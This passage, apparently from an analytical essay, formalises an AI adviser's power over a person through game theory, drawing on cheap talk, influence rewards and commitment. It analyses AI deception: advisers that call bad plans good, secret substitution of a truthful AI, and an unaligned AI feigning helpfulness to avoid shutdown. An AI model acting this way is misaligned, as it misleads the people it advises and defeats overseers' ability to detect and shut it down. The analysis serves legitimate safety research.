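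Only the probability of necessity requires a *structural* causal game, but a modeller who knows just the probabilities can still find upper and lower limits for it. The person who accepts 80% of the plans an AI calls good and 20% of those it calls bad would accept regardless of the message on somewhere between 0% and 20% of occasions. If the alternative to "good" is "bad", the message therefore made the difference in between 75% and 100% of the cases where they heard "good" and accepted. When responses are certain, as with the truthful AI, the two limits are equal.

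Hammond and colleagues define the interventions and counterfactuals used in these formulas, but they do not define power. The policy effect and its maximum apply their definition of a pre-policy intervention to Dahl's difference, and neither is a published measure of power in causal games. The probability of necessity is a standard quantity in work on causation. The message effect closely resembles Hammond and colleagues' published definition of blame.

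### Telling help from harm

None of these four quantities distinguishes good advice from bad. Ben, for example, follows the AI out of habit. A malicious AI could call every good plan bad and three in seven bad plans good. Ben would then accept 0.7 × 3/7 = 30% of plans, the same proportion as with a truthful AI, but all of them would be bad. For both AIs, the message effect is 1, the policy effect is 0.3, and Ben would have rejected every plan he accepted without an adviser. The maximum policy effect is also the same, since it depends on Ben's habit and not on which AI he has.

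The difference appears in the person's expected utility, which a modeller can report separately:

| Adviser and person | Policy effect | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 0 |
| Truthful AI, person who adapts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AI that also calls one in seven bad plans good, person who adapts | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Malicious AI, Ben | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Truthful advice happens to score 0.3 in both columns because each accepted plan is good and worth exactly 1.

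A person who knows the AI's rule and responds optimally cannot lose on average by having an adviser, because they could always ignore the advice. So a person who does lose on average must either not know the rule or not respond optimally to it. A gain doesn't show that the advice is honest, since the AI in the third row misleads the person about 10% of plans and still leaves them better off than they would be alone. An average payoff also doesn't show how much the person could still get if the AI started working against them.

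The modeller can also measure harm by changing the response in Dahl's formula from accepting a plan to accepting a *bad* plan. The policy effect is then how much the AI raises the chance that the person accepts a bad plan. It is 0 for the truthful AI, 0.1 for the AI that misleads the person on one in seven bad plans, and 0.3 for the malicious AI advising Ben.

Hammond and colleagues' definition of blame, which they adapt from earlier work, takes this approach. Let d be what an agent did, d′ an alternative, and φ the event for which someone might blame it. Their formula starts with

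δ = max(0, P(φ | do(d)) − P(φ | do(d′))),

with policies held fixed. It then reduces the blame if the alternative would have been costly to the agent:

blame = δ × (S − extra cost of d′) / S,

where S is a number, larger than the cost of any action, that sets how much costs count. If the alternative would have cost the agent no more than what it did, the extra cost is 0.

Suppose the approval-seeking AI secretly replaces a truthful one and calls every plan good, and the person keeps following its advice. If φ is accepting a bad plan, saying "good" rather than "bad" makes δ = 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The AI would lose its payoff of 1 by saying "bad", so if S is 2, its degree of blame is 0.7 × (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.35. Discounting blame for this loss makes sense for someone who acted under threat, but it is harder to justify for an AI that would lose only approval. A larger S makes the discount smaller. Dahl's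 measure has no such discount, since it does not depend on what A stands to lose.

Li and Dennis associate power with harm more directly in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. They worry about teams of cooperating AI systems in which one agent's failure or hostility could destroy the reward of all the others, and argue for training teams to avoid concentrating power in this way.

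### Rewarding an AI for influence

Researchers have also used measures of influence to train AI systems. In an early example, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents in simulated games an extra reward for affecting what other agents did. Applied to the plan-approval example, their reward for sending message m is

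Σ P(choice | m) × log [P(choice | m) / P(choice)],

summed over the person's possible choices. P(choice) is the average probability of that choice over all the messages the AI might have sent, weighted by how often it sends them. The formula is a standard way to measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It gives 0 if the message makes no difference.

With the truthful AI, the person accepts 30% of plans overall. After "good" they always accept, so the reward is log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits. After "bad" they always reject, so the reward is log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. The average is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88 bits. Jaques and colleagues prove that this average equals the *mutual information* between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

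This quantity can differ sharply from Dahl's. Suppose an AI calls every plan good and Ben accepts them all. The message effect is 1, because Ben would have rejected any plan the AI called bad. But the influence reward is 0, because the AI always says "good", so Ben's response to "good" is the same as his average behaviour. An AI that completely controls someone and always uses that control in the same way would get no reward for influence. The formula also doesn't show whether the AI made acceptance more or less likely.

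Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games with five agents each. In *Cleanup*, agents collect apples, but the apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many of them. Both games tempt agents to take apples and leave the restraint or the work to others. The researchers tried three versions of the reward, one based on visible actions, one on messages, and one in which each agent used its own predictions of how others would respond. They compared the group's total reward with that of a standard learning method and of an earlier method that discourages inequality:

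| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning method | 89 | 485 |
| Inequality-averse agents | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version improved on the standard method, but each beat the inequality-averse agents in only one of the two games. One agent in *Cleanup* learned to move only when it was going to collect an apple, so other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples they couldn't see.

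In a simpler test, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents with standard training never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but the reward was for changing that agent's behaviour. A reward of this kind could in principle also encourage shutting a free agent in a box, since that would change its behaviour too.

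Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that influence through messages is safer, because a listener trained only on its own reward will learn to ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to get more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost its influence, which might not happen in a single encounter.

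The plan-approval example suggests that a listener who adapts is only partly protected. Suppose an AI receives only the influence reward, and the person knows its rule. The AI gets the most reward, 1 bit on average, if the person accepts half of all plans. It can achieve this by labeling all the good plans and two in seven of the bad ones "good". A plan with that label is actually good with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%, so the person should still accept it. The messages are useful to the person, as Jaques and colleagues predicted, but the person's average payoff is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, compared with 0.3 if the messages were truthful.

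### Reasoning patterns and deception

Some definitions identify the kind of influence an agent has a reason to use, without measuring how much influence it has. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) examines what must be true of a multi-agent influence diagram for an agent to care which action it takes. The paper identifies four patterns of reasoning, including signalling and manipulation, each corresponding to a pattern of paths in the diagram. In the plan-approval example, the AI's message is a signal because the AI can see the plan and the person cannot.

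Pfeffer and Gal prove that these four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about its decision, as long as agents never make distinctions that don't matter. This assumption rules out, for example, a person who reacts differently to two messages even though treating them alike would lose the person nothing. If one of the patterns is present, the agent cares about its decision for some probabilities and payoffs. Like the path criterion for incentives, the patterns show what kinds of influence are possible but not how strong they are. The approval-seeking AI and the shared-goal AI both have a path of this kind, but only one has a reason to tell the truth. Antos and Pfeffer later applied the theory to games in which players have private information in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, partly because equilibria in such games can take a lot of computation to find.

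In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) define deception in three steps. Suppose the agents are in a Nash equilibrium π.

An AI has an incentive to *influence* a person's decision D if it has some policy that is not a best response, and every optimal response by the person to that policy would make D different from what it is in π.

An AI has an incentive to *signal* a variable V, such as the quality of a plan, if it has an incentive to influence a person's decision D but would not have one if the person could see V.

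It has an incentive to *deceive* the person about V if it has an incentive to signal V and

D ≠ D_V,

where D_V is what the person would do if they could see V and responded optimally, with everyone else's policies unchanged.

Their main example is a human who has to decide whether to shut down an AI. The AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. It gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down, plus 1 if it behaves as its type prefers and minus 1 if it doesn't. The human gets 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and −1 for a mistake. In one equilibrium, the AI always helps humans, whatever its type, and the human shuts down only AIs that do not help, so the human never shuts it down. If the unaligned AI had shown its type by refusing to help, the human would have shut it down, so the AI has an incentive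 to influence the decision. If the human could see the AI's type, the human would ignore its behaviour and shut it down if it were unaligned, so the AI also has an incentive to deceive the human.

The human accepts this only because the AI is as likely to be aligned as not. If only 30% of such AIs were aligned, leaving on an AI that acts helpfully would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the human would do better to shut it down. The deceptive policy would then fail for the same reason that the approval-seeking AI cannot persuade an informed person to accept plans that are usually bad.

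In the plan-approval example, the definition gives sensible results for the AI that shares the person's goal. In the equilibrium where it tells the truth, the AI has an incentive to influence the person and to signal the plan's quality. But it has no incentive to deceive, because the person chooses exactly as they would if they could see the plan themselves.

The approval-seeking AI has no incentive to influence the person by this definition, and so no incentive to deceive them. The person rejects every plan in every Nash equilibrium, so the AI gets 0 whatever it does, and all of its policies are best responses. This fits a policy effect of 0. But if the AI secretly replaces a truthful one and persuades a trusting person to accept bad plans, it deceives them in the ordinary sense. The definition does not apply to this case because the person is not responding optimally to the AI's actual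 rule, so the policies are not an equilibrium. To cover this case, a modeller has to drop the assumption that the person knows the rule.

Ward and colleagues define deception without referring to beliefs or intentions, because these are hard to attribute to AI systems. Their definition also covers omissions, and even cases where an AI denies someone access to information it does not have itself. They prove that nobody can be deceived, in this sense, about a variable they can see. They also prove that in a two-player game, an AI with an incentive to signal something has an incentive to deceive if and only if its policy is not truthful. A policy is *truthful* here if the person always acts as if they had seen the variable, so an AI could have a truthful policy without making any literally true statements.

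### The ability to achieve goals

A different tradition treats power as an ability to get what one wants, rather than a relation to another person. midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extend a measure that researchers had used to study whether a single AI would seek power. (The usernames belong to Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner.) For one agent, POWER is the best reward it can achieve, averaged over the goals it might have. With several agents, the result also depends on what the others do:

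POWER(i, σ) = average over i's goals of max over i's actions of i's expected reward,

where σ is the set of everyone's strategies and the others keep to theirs.

In the plan-approval example, suppose an AI's goal is equally likely to be acceptance or rejection, and it gets 1 if the person makes that choice and 0 otherwise. If the person follows the AI's advice, the AI can always achieve its goal, so its POWER is 1. If the person rejects everything, the AI achieves its goal only when that goal is rejection, so its POWER is 0.5. Dahl would say that the AI has no power over this second person, who makes the same choice whatever the AI does. POWER is still 0.5 because it counts outcomes that would have happened anyway, like drivers keeping to the right in Dahl's example.

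By the main theorem, if the players' rewards always add up to a constant c, their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium. In one game, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins 1 from the other if the sides match, and loses 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, each player could win 1 by choosing the right side while the other stayed the same, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect to win anything, and the total is 0. As players get better, they make fewer mistakes that others can exploit.

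Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the post that it seemed odd for total POWER to be greater when everyone plays badly. TurnTrout replied that this reflected something real, since bad players leave each other more opportunities. The theorem does not cover the plan-approval example, where rewards do not add up to a constant and a truthful adviser can gain influence while making the person better off. TurnTrout also left out the power that comes from committing first, as when one driver in a game of chicken tears off the steering wheel and forces the other to swerve.

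In another informal post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, midco proposes a measure of how much a player's action affects an outcome. In one example, a referee tosses a coin, all the players shout the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Players who shout "heads" always win, but their shouting doesn't affect the outcome. The measure therefore accounts for what caused each action before crediting it, which would also deal with Dahl's chameleon senator.

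More recent work on power also tends to focus on what an agent can bring about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026) defines a group's *actual powers* as the sets of results that remain possible once the group has chosen an action. When the AI says "good", the person can still accept or reject, so both results remain possible. By this definition, the AI cannot restrict the person's choice, even if the person always follows its advice and the message effect is 1.

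There does not seem to be a published definition of one agent's power over another in causal games, though two recent frameworks come close. Kerkhove and colleagues can identify which agent's action was a cause of a result, but this does not quantify power. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* builds on structural causal games but covers only a single agent, and leaves games with several agents to future work. For experiments, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical definition of influence between AI agents, as the ability to deliberately steer another agent's behaviour towards an intended outcome. It estimates this by comparing how often one agent approves another's proposals when the proposer has and has not been told to influence it.

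## When several equilibria give several answers

An approval-seeking AI has no power over a person who knows its rule, because the person rejects every plan in every equilibrium. With the shared-goal AI, the person's behavior varies between equilibria, so "what they would otherwise do" can have more than one value.

### Three equilibria with a shared-goal AI

The shared-goal AI gains or loses 1 whenever the person does, and their game has three kinds of equilibrium:

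| Equilibrium | What the AI says | What the person accepts | Message effect | Acceptance compared with no adviser | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | "Good" about good plans, "bad" about bad ones | Plans called good | 1 | +30 points | 0.3 |
| Ignored | Too little to change the person's mind | Nothing | 0 | No change | 0 |
| Reversed | "Bad" about good plans, "good" about bad ones | Plans called bad | −1 | +30 points | 0.3 |

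No other message effect is possible. Let a be the probability that the person accepts after hearing "good", and b the probability that they accept after hearing "bad", so the message effect is a − b. When the plan is good, the AI's expected utility is a if it says "good" and b if it says "bad". When the plan is bad, these become −a and −b.

If a is greater than b, the AI does strictly better by telling the truth about both kinds of plan. The person's only best response to a truthful AI is to accept after "good" and reject after "bad", so a = 1, b = 0 and the effect is 1. If a is less than b, the same reasoning with the words swapped gives −1. If a equals b, the effect is 0 and the person accepts good and bad plans equally often. They get 0.3a − 0.7a = −0.4a, which is highest when a is 0, so they reject everything.

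An effect of 0.5 therefore can't be part of an equilibrium. If the person trusts the AI even slightly, the AI has a reason to be completely truthful, and the person then has a reason to trust it completely.

In the equilibrium where the person ignores the AI, its messages may still carry some information. Suppose the AI says "good" for every good plan and for half of the bad ones. A plan it calls good is then good with probability 0.3 / 0.65, or about 46%, so the person should still reject it. The AI has no reason to be more accurate, because the person rejects the plan whatever it says.

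Economists call messages *cheap talk* if sending them does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a similar game in which a firm wants to give a job applicant, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally wants the same thing. She could tell the truth, say the opposite, or say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, as long as the firm understands her code. Farrell and Rabin consider these equilibria essentially the same, since Sally always gets the right job. The equilibrium in which the firm ignores Sally is essentially different. Economists call it a *babbling* equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

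The plan-approval example follows the same pattern. Oberman's measure takes absolute values, so it gives 1 for both the truthful and the reversed equilibrium, but the disagreement between 1 and 0 remains.

### Reporting more than one answer

The most cautious response is to report every value, here {−1, 0, 1}. This assumes that the AI and the person are in some equilibrium, but not which one. Reporting only the lowest and highest values is less informative, because every message effect lies between −1 and 1 and the range doesn't show that only three values are possible.

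Observations can rule out some equilibria. Hammond and colleagues keep only those in which the observed events had a positive probability. If the person accepts a plan that the AI called good, only the truthful equilibrium is left. If the person rejects a plan that the AI called bad, that rules out only the reversed equilibrium, so the person might be trusting the AI or ignoring it.

A modeller can also make only claims that hold in every equilibrium. In this example, the person never accepts a bad plan, and their average payoff is never below 0. These claims are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the AI harms the person. But the modeller cannot say that the AI has any power over the person, because in one equilibrium it has none.

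These claims depend on the two sides being in the same equilibrium. If the AI tells the truth but the person thinks it says "good" to mean "bad" and "bad" to mean "good", the person will accept all the bad plans and none of the good ones, and lose 0.7 per plan on average. No equilibrium of the game has a result nearly as bad.

Hammond and colleagues also allow a modeller to put a probability distribution over policies. Suppose we give the truthful equilibrium a 90% chance, the ignored one 8% and the reversed one 2%. The average message effect is then 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88. This single number depends on probabilities that are not part of the game. It can also be misleading, because a modeller who considers the truthful and reversed equilibria equally likely and rules out the third gets an average of 0, even though the AI's message determines the person's choice in both.

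Economists who estimate the effects of policies from data on games have the same problem. Canen and Song (2019) observe in *Counterfactual Analysis under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement* that researchers often consider only some of the equilibria, a choice that "can be hard to justify". They suggest that when several versions of a model fit the data equally well, researchers favour those whose predictions change least if the rule for selecting an equilibrium is slightly wrong.

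Considering robustness also helps when choosing what to measure. If we move ten percentage points of probability from the truthful equilibrium to the reversed one, the average message effect falls by 0.2, but the average acceptance rate and the person's average payoff stay the same.

### Ruling out equilibria

Game theorists have developed *refinements*, extra conditions an equilibrium must meet to count as plausible. The best-known ones do not help here.

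*Subgame perfection* requires agents to choose best responses in every part of the game that can be solved separately, even parts they never reach. Hammond and colleagues illustrate it with two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and may break things if it moves quickly. The second sees the first robot's speed and decides whether to patrol for breakages, which uses a little energy. In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second would patrol whatever the first did. But patrolling after a slow move would waste energy, since nothing is broken, so this equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

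In the plan-approval example, the AI's decision and the person's rely on each other, so a modeller can't solve either one on its own. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect, including the one in which the person ignores the AI.

*Trembling-hand perfection* requires an equilibrium to survive at least one pattern of very rare mistakes. In another equilibrium of the warehouse game, the first robot moves slowly and the second patrols only after a quick move. The first robot's expected payoff is 2 at either speed. But if the second robot occasionally fails to get in its way by mistake, moving quickly becomes slightly better, so trembling-hand perfection rules this equilibrium out.

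Allowing for rare mistakes does not rule out the equilibrium in which the person ignores the AI's message. Suppose the person accepts one plan in a thousand by mistake, whatever the AI says. The AI still has no reason to prefer one message to the other, so it may choose between them at random, and the person should still ignore the message. The same argument applies however rare the mistakes are.

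*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains why standard refinements fail for cheap talk in general. Many refinements restrict what people may conclude from a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. But when messages don't directly affect payoffs, the sender loses nothing by using all of them, and then there are no unsent messages for these restrictions to apply to.

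*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), by the economist Joseph Farrell, introduces a refinement called *neologism-proofness* that does remove the ignored equilibrium. It assumes that the sender and listener already share a language, so the listener understands the literal meaning of an unexpected statement and only has to decide whether to believe it. Such a statement is credible if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom it is true. An equilibrium fails the test if some sender could make a credible unexpected statement.

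Suppose the person is ignoring the shared-goal AI, and the AI finds a new way to say "this plan really is good". If the person believed it, the AI would gain 1 when the plan is good and lose 1 when it is bad. The AI would therefore benefit from saying this only when it is true, so the statement is credible and the equilibrium in which the person ignores the AI fails.

The approval-seeking AI can't escape this way. It would gain from being believed whether or not the plan was good, so the person has no reason to believe it. Its only equilibrium outcome passes the test, and its power remains 0.

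The truthful and reversed equilibria are both neologism-proof, because the shared-goal AI already gets the best possible result for each plan in both and has nothing to gain from a new statement. In *Meaningful Talk*, Streb and Torrens add a requirement that messages convey information through their literal meaning, which rules out equilibria that use words in an unusual sense. With both conditions, only the truthful equilibrium is left, and the message effect is 1.

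Farrell's test can be too strict, since in some games no equilibrium passes it. Chen and colleagues point out that this happens in the leading example of a standard model of cheap talk. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) also finds the test too demanding, because it can reject a game's only equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues propose a milder condition. They consider senders who want the receiver to think their type is somewhat higher than it is, and require that the lowest type would not do better by proving its type. This rules out many uninformative equilibria in their model, but none in the plan-approval example. The lowest type there is an AI with a bad plan, and the person would still reject the plan if the AI proved it was bad.

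The simplifying assumption that as much information gets through as incentives allow does not always hold. Farrell and Rabin give a counterexample. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, the firm will hire her for that task, which is worth 2 to her. If the firm doesn't know, it will hire her as a manager, which is worth 3. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the task, but only because the firm interprets anything she says, even "I refuse to tell you", as naming one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin think it more plausible that she would keep quiet.

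### Learning and convention

Another approach is to ask which equilibrium people and AIs would reach through experience. Hofbauer and Huttegger's *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (2008) studies this for games with two states, two signals and two responses, in which both sides want the response to match the state. The shared-goal version of the plan-approval example becomes one of these games if we add 1 to both payoffs whenever the plan is bad, which does not affect anyone's incentives.

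They imagine a large population of senders and a large population of receivers, in which rules that do better than average become more common. If the two states are equally likely, the populations learn to communicate from almost any starting point. If one state is more likely than the other, as here, where bad plans are more likely than good ones, a significant share of starting points leads to equilibria in which the receivers ignore the senders. Jaeger (2008) found a similar result for a broader class of games in which some signals cost more than others.

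Hofbauer and Huttegger then add a small amount of random experimentation. Let p be the probability of the more common state. A situation close to complete ignoring is stable if

(receivers' rate of experimentation) / (senders' rate) < 2(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²).

In the plan-approval example, p is 0.7 and the right-hand side is 0.32 / 0.58, or about 0.55. If people try new rules less than about half as often as AIs do, the two sides may keep ignoring each other indefinitely. Simulations suggest that above this threshold they almost always learn to communicate. If only one plan in twenty were good, the threshold would be about 1.8, because rejecting everything would rarely be a mistake, so people would gain less from listening.

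Learning of this kind is as likely to produce the reversed language as the truthful one. According to *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), the philosopher Brian Skyrms thinks that signals get their meaning when a population happens to settle on one of several languages that would work equally well.

Farrell and Rabin argue that listeners who already speak the language start from a statement's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They call the babbling equilibrium "absurd" when two people share a language and have no reason to lie. The same could apply to a person and an AI trained on human writing, if the person knows that the AI shares their goal.

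A few people who take the AI literally can make a large difference. Suppose one person in a hundred believes whatever the AI says and the rest reject everything. The shared-goal AI now does better by telling the truth, and once it does, the others should start listening. The AI stays indifferent between its messages only if the others accept about 1% of the plans it calls bad, which exactly cancels the effect of the person who believes it. Chen and colleagues use perturbations of this kind, with a few honest senders and trusting receivers, to justify their condition. By contrast, the reversed equilibrium survives until at least half of people take the AI literally.

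In *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, Lai and Lim (2018) had people play games in which the sender could reveal everything. Players used the fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. When it was not, senders departed from it in ways that Farrell's test predicts. This supports the test as a guide to how people behave, but the study did not test AI senders.

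### Fixing the AI's rule

Much of the indeterminacy disappears if the modeller asks about the effect of a specific rule instead of a specific message. Suppose a developer makes the shared-goal AI truthful, and the person knows it. This rules out the ignored and reversed equilibria, because the AI can't adapt its rule to what the person expects. The person has one best response, so the policy effect is 0.3, as before, whereas the message effect in the original game could be −1, 0 or 1.

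The same would be true if the AI could commit to a rule. In either case, the person faces an ordinary decision problem, which has a single solution unless two options tie for best.

The message effect can be undetermined even after the modeller fixes the rule. If the AI calls every plan good and the person knows it, they reject every plan, so the policy effect is 0. But they never hear "bad", so a best-responding person could respond to it in any way. If they would accept after "bad" with probability b, the message effect is 0 − b, which can take any value from −1 to 0.

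Ties are an exception. Suppose the AI calls all the good plans good and three in seven of the bad ones good too. A plan that it calls good is then good with probability exactly one half, so the person is indifferent and might accept anywhere from 0% to 60% of plans. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) follows standard practice in work on persuasion by assuming that the person breaks ties in the sender's favour, which makes the policy effect 0.6. The AI could have almost the same effect without this assumption. If it called 42% of bad plans good instead of three in seven (about 42.9%), the person would strictly prefer to accept, and the policy effect would be 0.594.

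Fixing the AI's rule settles only one side of the comparison, because Dahl's measure also needs a baseline. With no adviser, that baseline is 0. But if half of all plans were good, a person deciding alone would be indifferent and might accept any proportion of them, so the policy effect of a truthful AI could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

The baseline can also be a game with several equilibria. Suppose that without the AI, the person would ask a colleague who can tell good plans from bad ones and wants the same results as the person. The two would then play the same game as the person and the shared-goal AI. If they understand each other, the person accepts 30% of plans without the AI, and a truthful AI has a policy effect of 0. If the person ignores the colleague, the policy effect is 0.3. Even when we know exactly what the AI does, we can't say what the person would do without it unless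 we know which equilibrium the person and the colleague would reach.

### A defect of the model or a fact about power

One view is that a model with several answers is unfinished. A particular person who hears "good" from a particular AI will accept with some definite probability, so a model that gives three answers has left out whatever determines that probability, such as the person's past experience. Settable systems, unlike causal games, specify this by design.

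The other view is that there are several answers because the AI's power depends on what it and the person expect of each other. Each side's abilities and goals are the same in all three equilibria, and only these expectations differ. The person listens to the AI because they expect it to be truthful, and the AI has a reason to be truthful because it expects the person to listen. If power does depend on such expectations, no formula that uses only payoffs, probabilities and information can determine how much of it the AI has.

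The first view is right about many practical cases. When people have used an AI for months, researchers can measure how they respond to it. A modeller who reports {−1, 0, 1} for such an AI is describing their own ignorance. The reversed equilibrium also deserves little weight wherever people and AIs share a language. The exact weight depends on how fully they share it, and *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) finds that predictions about communication are sensitive to this.

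But the missing information is about expectations, so learning more about the payoffs or the plans would not help us choose between the truthful and ignored equilibria. If nobody has used the AI yet, there may be no settled expectations to discover, and then both 1 and 0 are reasonable answers.

Someone can also change expectations on purpose. Suppose people ignore a shared-goal AI, and its developer announces that the AI calls a plan good only when the plan is good. If people believe the announcement, they will start to follow the AI's advice, and the AI will then have a reason to make the announcement true. The AI's message effect rises from 0 to 1, although nobody has altered the AI, the plans or anyone's goals. Part of the power belongs to the developer, and a model that contains only the AI and the person cannot represent that part.

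## Commitment by the AI and the person's best response

Once the person knows the AI's fixed rule, they face an ordinary decision problem. An AI that can fix its own rule in advance can choose one by anticipating the person's response. This gives the approval-seeking AI power that it doesn't have in any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

### Moving first in a small game

In a *Stackelberg game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a policy. The other player (the follower) sees that policy and chooses a best response. Mishra and colleagues use this example, where the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's:

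| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays top and the follower plays left, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower plays right, and both do better, with 3 for the leader and 2 for the follower. But once the follower has settled on right, the leader would prefer to switch to top and get 4, so a promise to play bottom only works if something holds the leader to it.

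In a mechanised graph, arrows normally run in both directions between the two players' decision rules, which creates a loop. Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as an intervention that fixes the leader's rule. This cuts the arrow from the follower's rule to the leader's but leaves the arrow in the other direction. Commitment therefore requires that the leader's rule stay fixed and that the follower know what it is.

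If the leader secretly commits to bottom, only the first requirement is met. The follower plays left, as in the original equilibrium, and the leader gets 1, which is less than the leader would get without committing. (Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff from secret commitment as 2, which doesn't match their table.)

The leader can do even better by committing to randomise. Let p be the probability that the leader plays top. The follower's expected payoff is p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right is a best response as long as p is at most 2/3. The leader's expected payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which reaches its maximum of 11/3 at p = 2/3.

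At that point the follower gets 2/3, less than the 1 they got without commitment, even though they know the leader's policy and respond optimally. This can't happen to the person in the plan-approval example, because they can always ignore the AI's advice.

### Calculating the best commitment

The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm devised the standard method for finding the leader's best commitment. For each action the follower could take, the modeller finds the leader's best policy among those that make that action a best response. Each of these problems is a *linear program*, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers can solve such problems quickly. The modeller then picks the solution with the highest payoff for the leader.

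| Follower's action | When it is a best response | Leader's payoff | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | p is at least 2/3 | 1 + p | 2, at p = 1 |
| Right | p is at most 2/3 | 3 + p | 11/3, at p = 2/3 |

Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show that these programs can be merged into one.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in two-player games the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the Nash equilibria of the same game without commitment. The main reason is that a leader can always commit to the policy they would have followed in a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium policy is still a best response to it. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players' choices.

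The leader must be able to commit to randomising, though. In the earlier game of matching coins, a player who commits to heads always loses. Committing to a random choice gives an average payoff of 0, the same as in equilibrium.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) adds that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a best commitment that involves no randomising is already part of a Nash equilibrium. Such a commitment can still help by settling which equilibrium the players reach, as when the shared-goal AI commits to telling the truth.

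### From no acceptance to 60%

The approval-seeking AI gains much more. Let g be the share of good plans that it calls good, and b the share of bad plans that it calls good. The person has four rules that don't involve randomising, so the method requires four linear programs:

| Person's rule | When it is a best response | Highest acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only after "good" | 0.3g ≥ 0.7b and 0.3(1 − g) ≤ 0.7(1 − b) | 60% |
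| Accept only after "bad" | The same, with the messages swapped | 60% |
| Always accept | Never | None |
| Always reject | Neither message raises confidence above one half | 0% |

In the first row, the acceptance rate is 0.3g + 0.7b. The AI should call every good plan good, since this raises acceptance and makes the message more believable. With g = 1, the first condition becomes b ≤ 3/7. The AI therefore calls three in seven bad plans good, and the person accepts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of plans.

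No rule can do better, even with more than two messages. The person accepts only when their confidence in the plan is at least one half, and their confidence has to average 0.3 across all the messages they hear. If they accepted more than 60% of plans, the average would be above 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

This is Kamenica and Gentzkow's result for the prosecutor and the judge. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still convicts 60% of all defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other communication game with the same payoffs would give the prosecutor a larger gain. So 0.6 is the most power that any form of communication could give the approval-seeking AI over a person who knows its rule and reasons correctly. Ben, who follows the AI out of habit, would accept every plan.

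Without commitment, the person accepts nothing in equilibrium, because an AI that sees a bad plan always has an incentive to call it good. The rule above requires the AI to call 40% of all plans bad and lose the person's approval each time. Those admissions make its other messages believable, so committing to the rule gives the AI more power than it would have if it could lie freely.

The limit falls as mistakes become more harmful. If accepting a bad plan reduced the person's payoff by 3 instead of 1, they would need to be 75% confident that a plan was good before accepting it, and the AI could get them to accept at most 0.3 / 0.75 = 40% of plans. As the loss from a bad plan becomes very large, the limit approaches the 30% that a truthful AI achieves.

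### Power without loss

Half of the plans that the person accepts under this rule are bad. The person's average payoff is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as with no adviser, even though the AI has changed their choice on 60% of plans.

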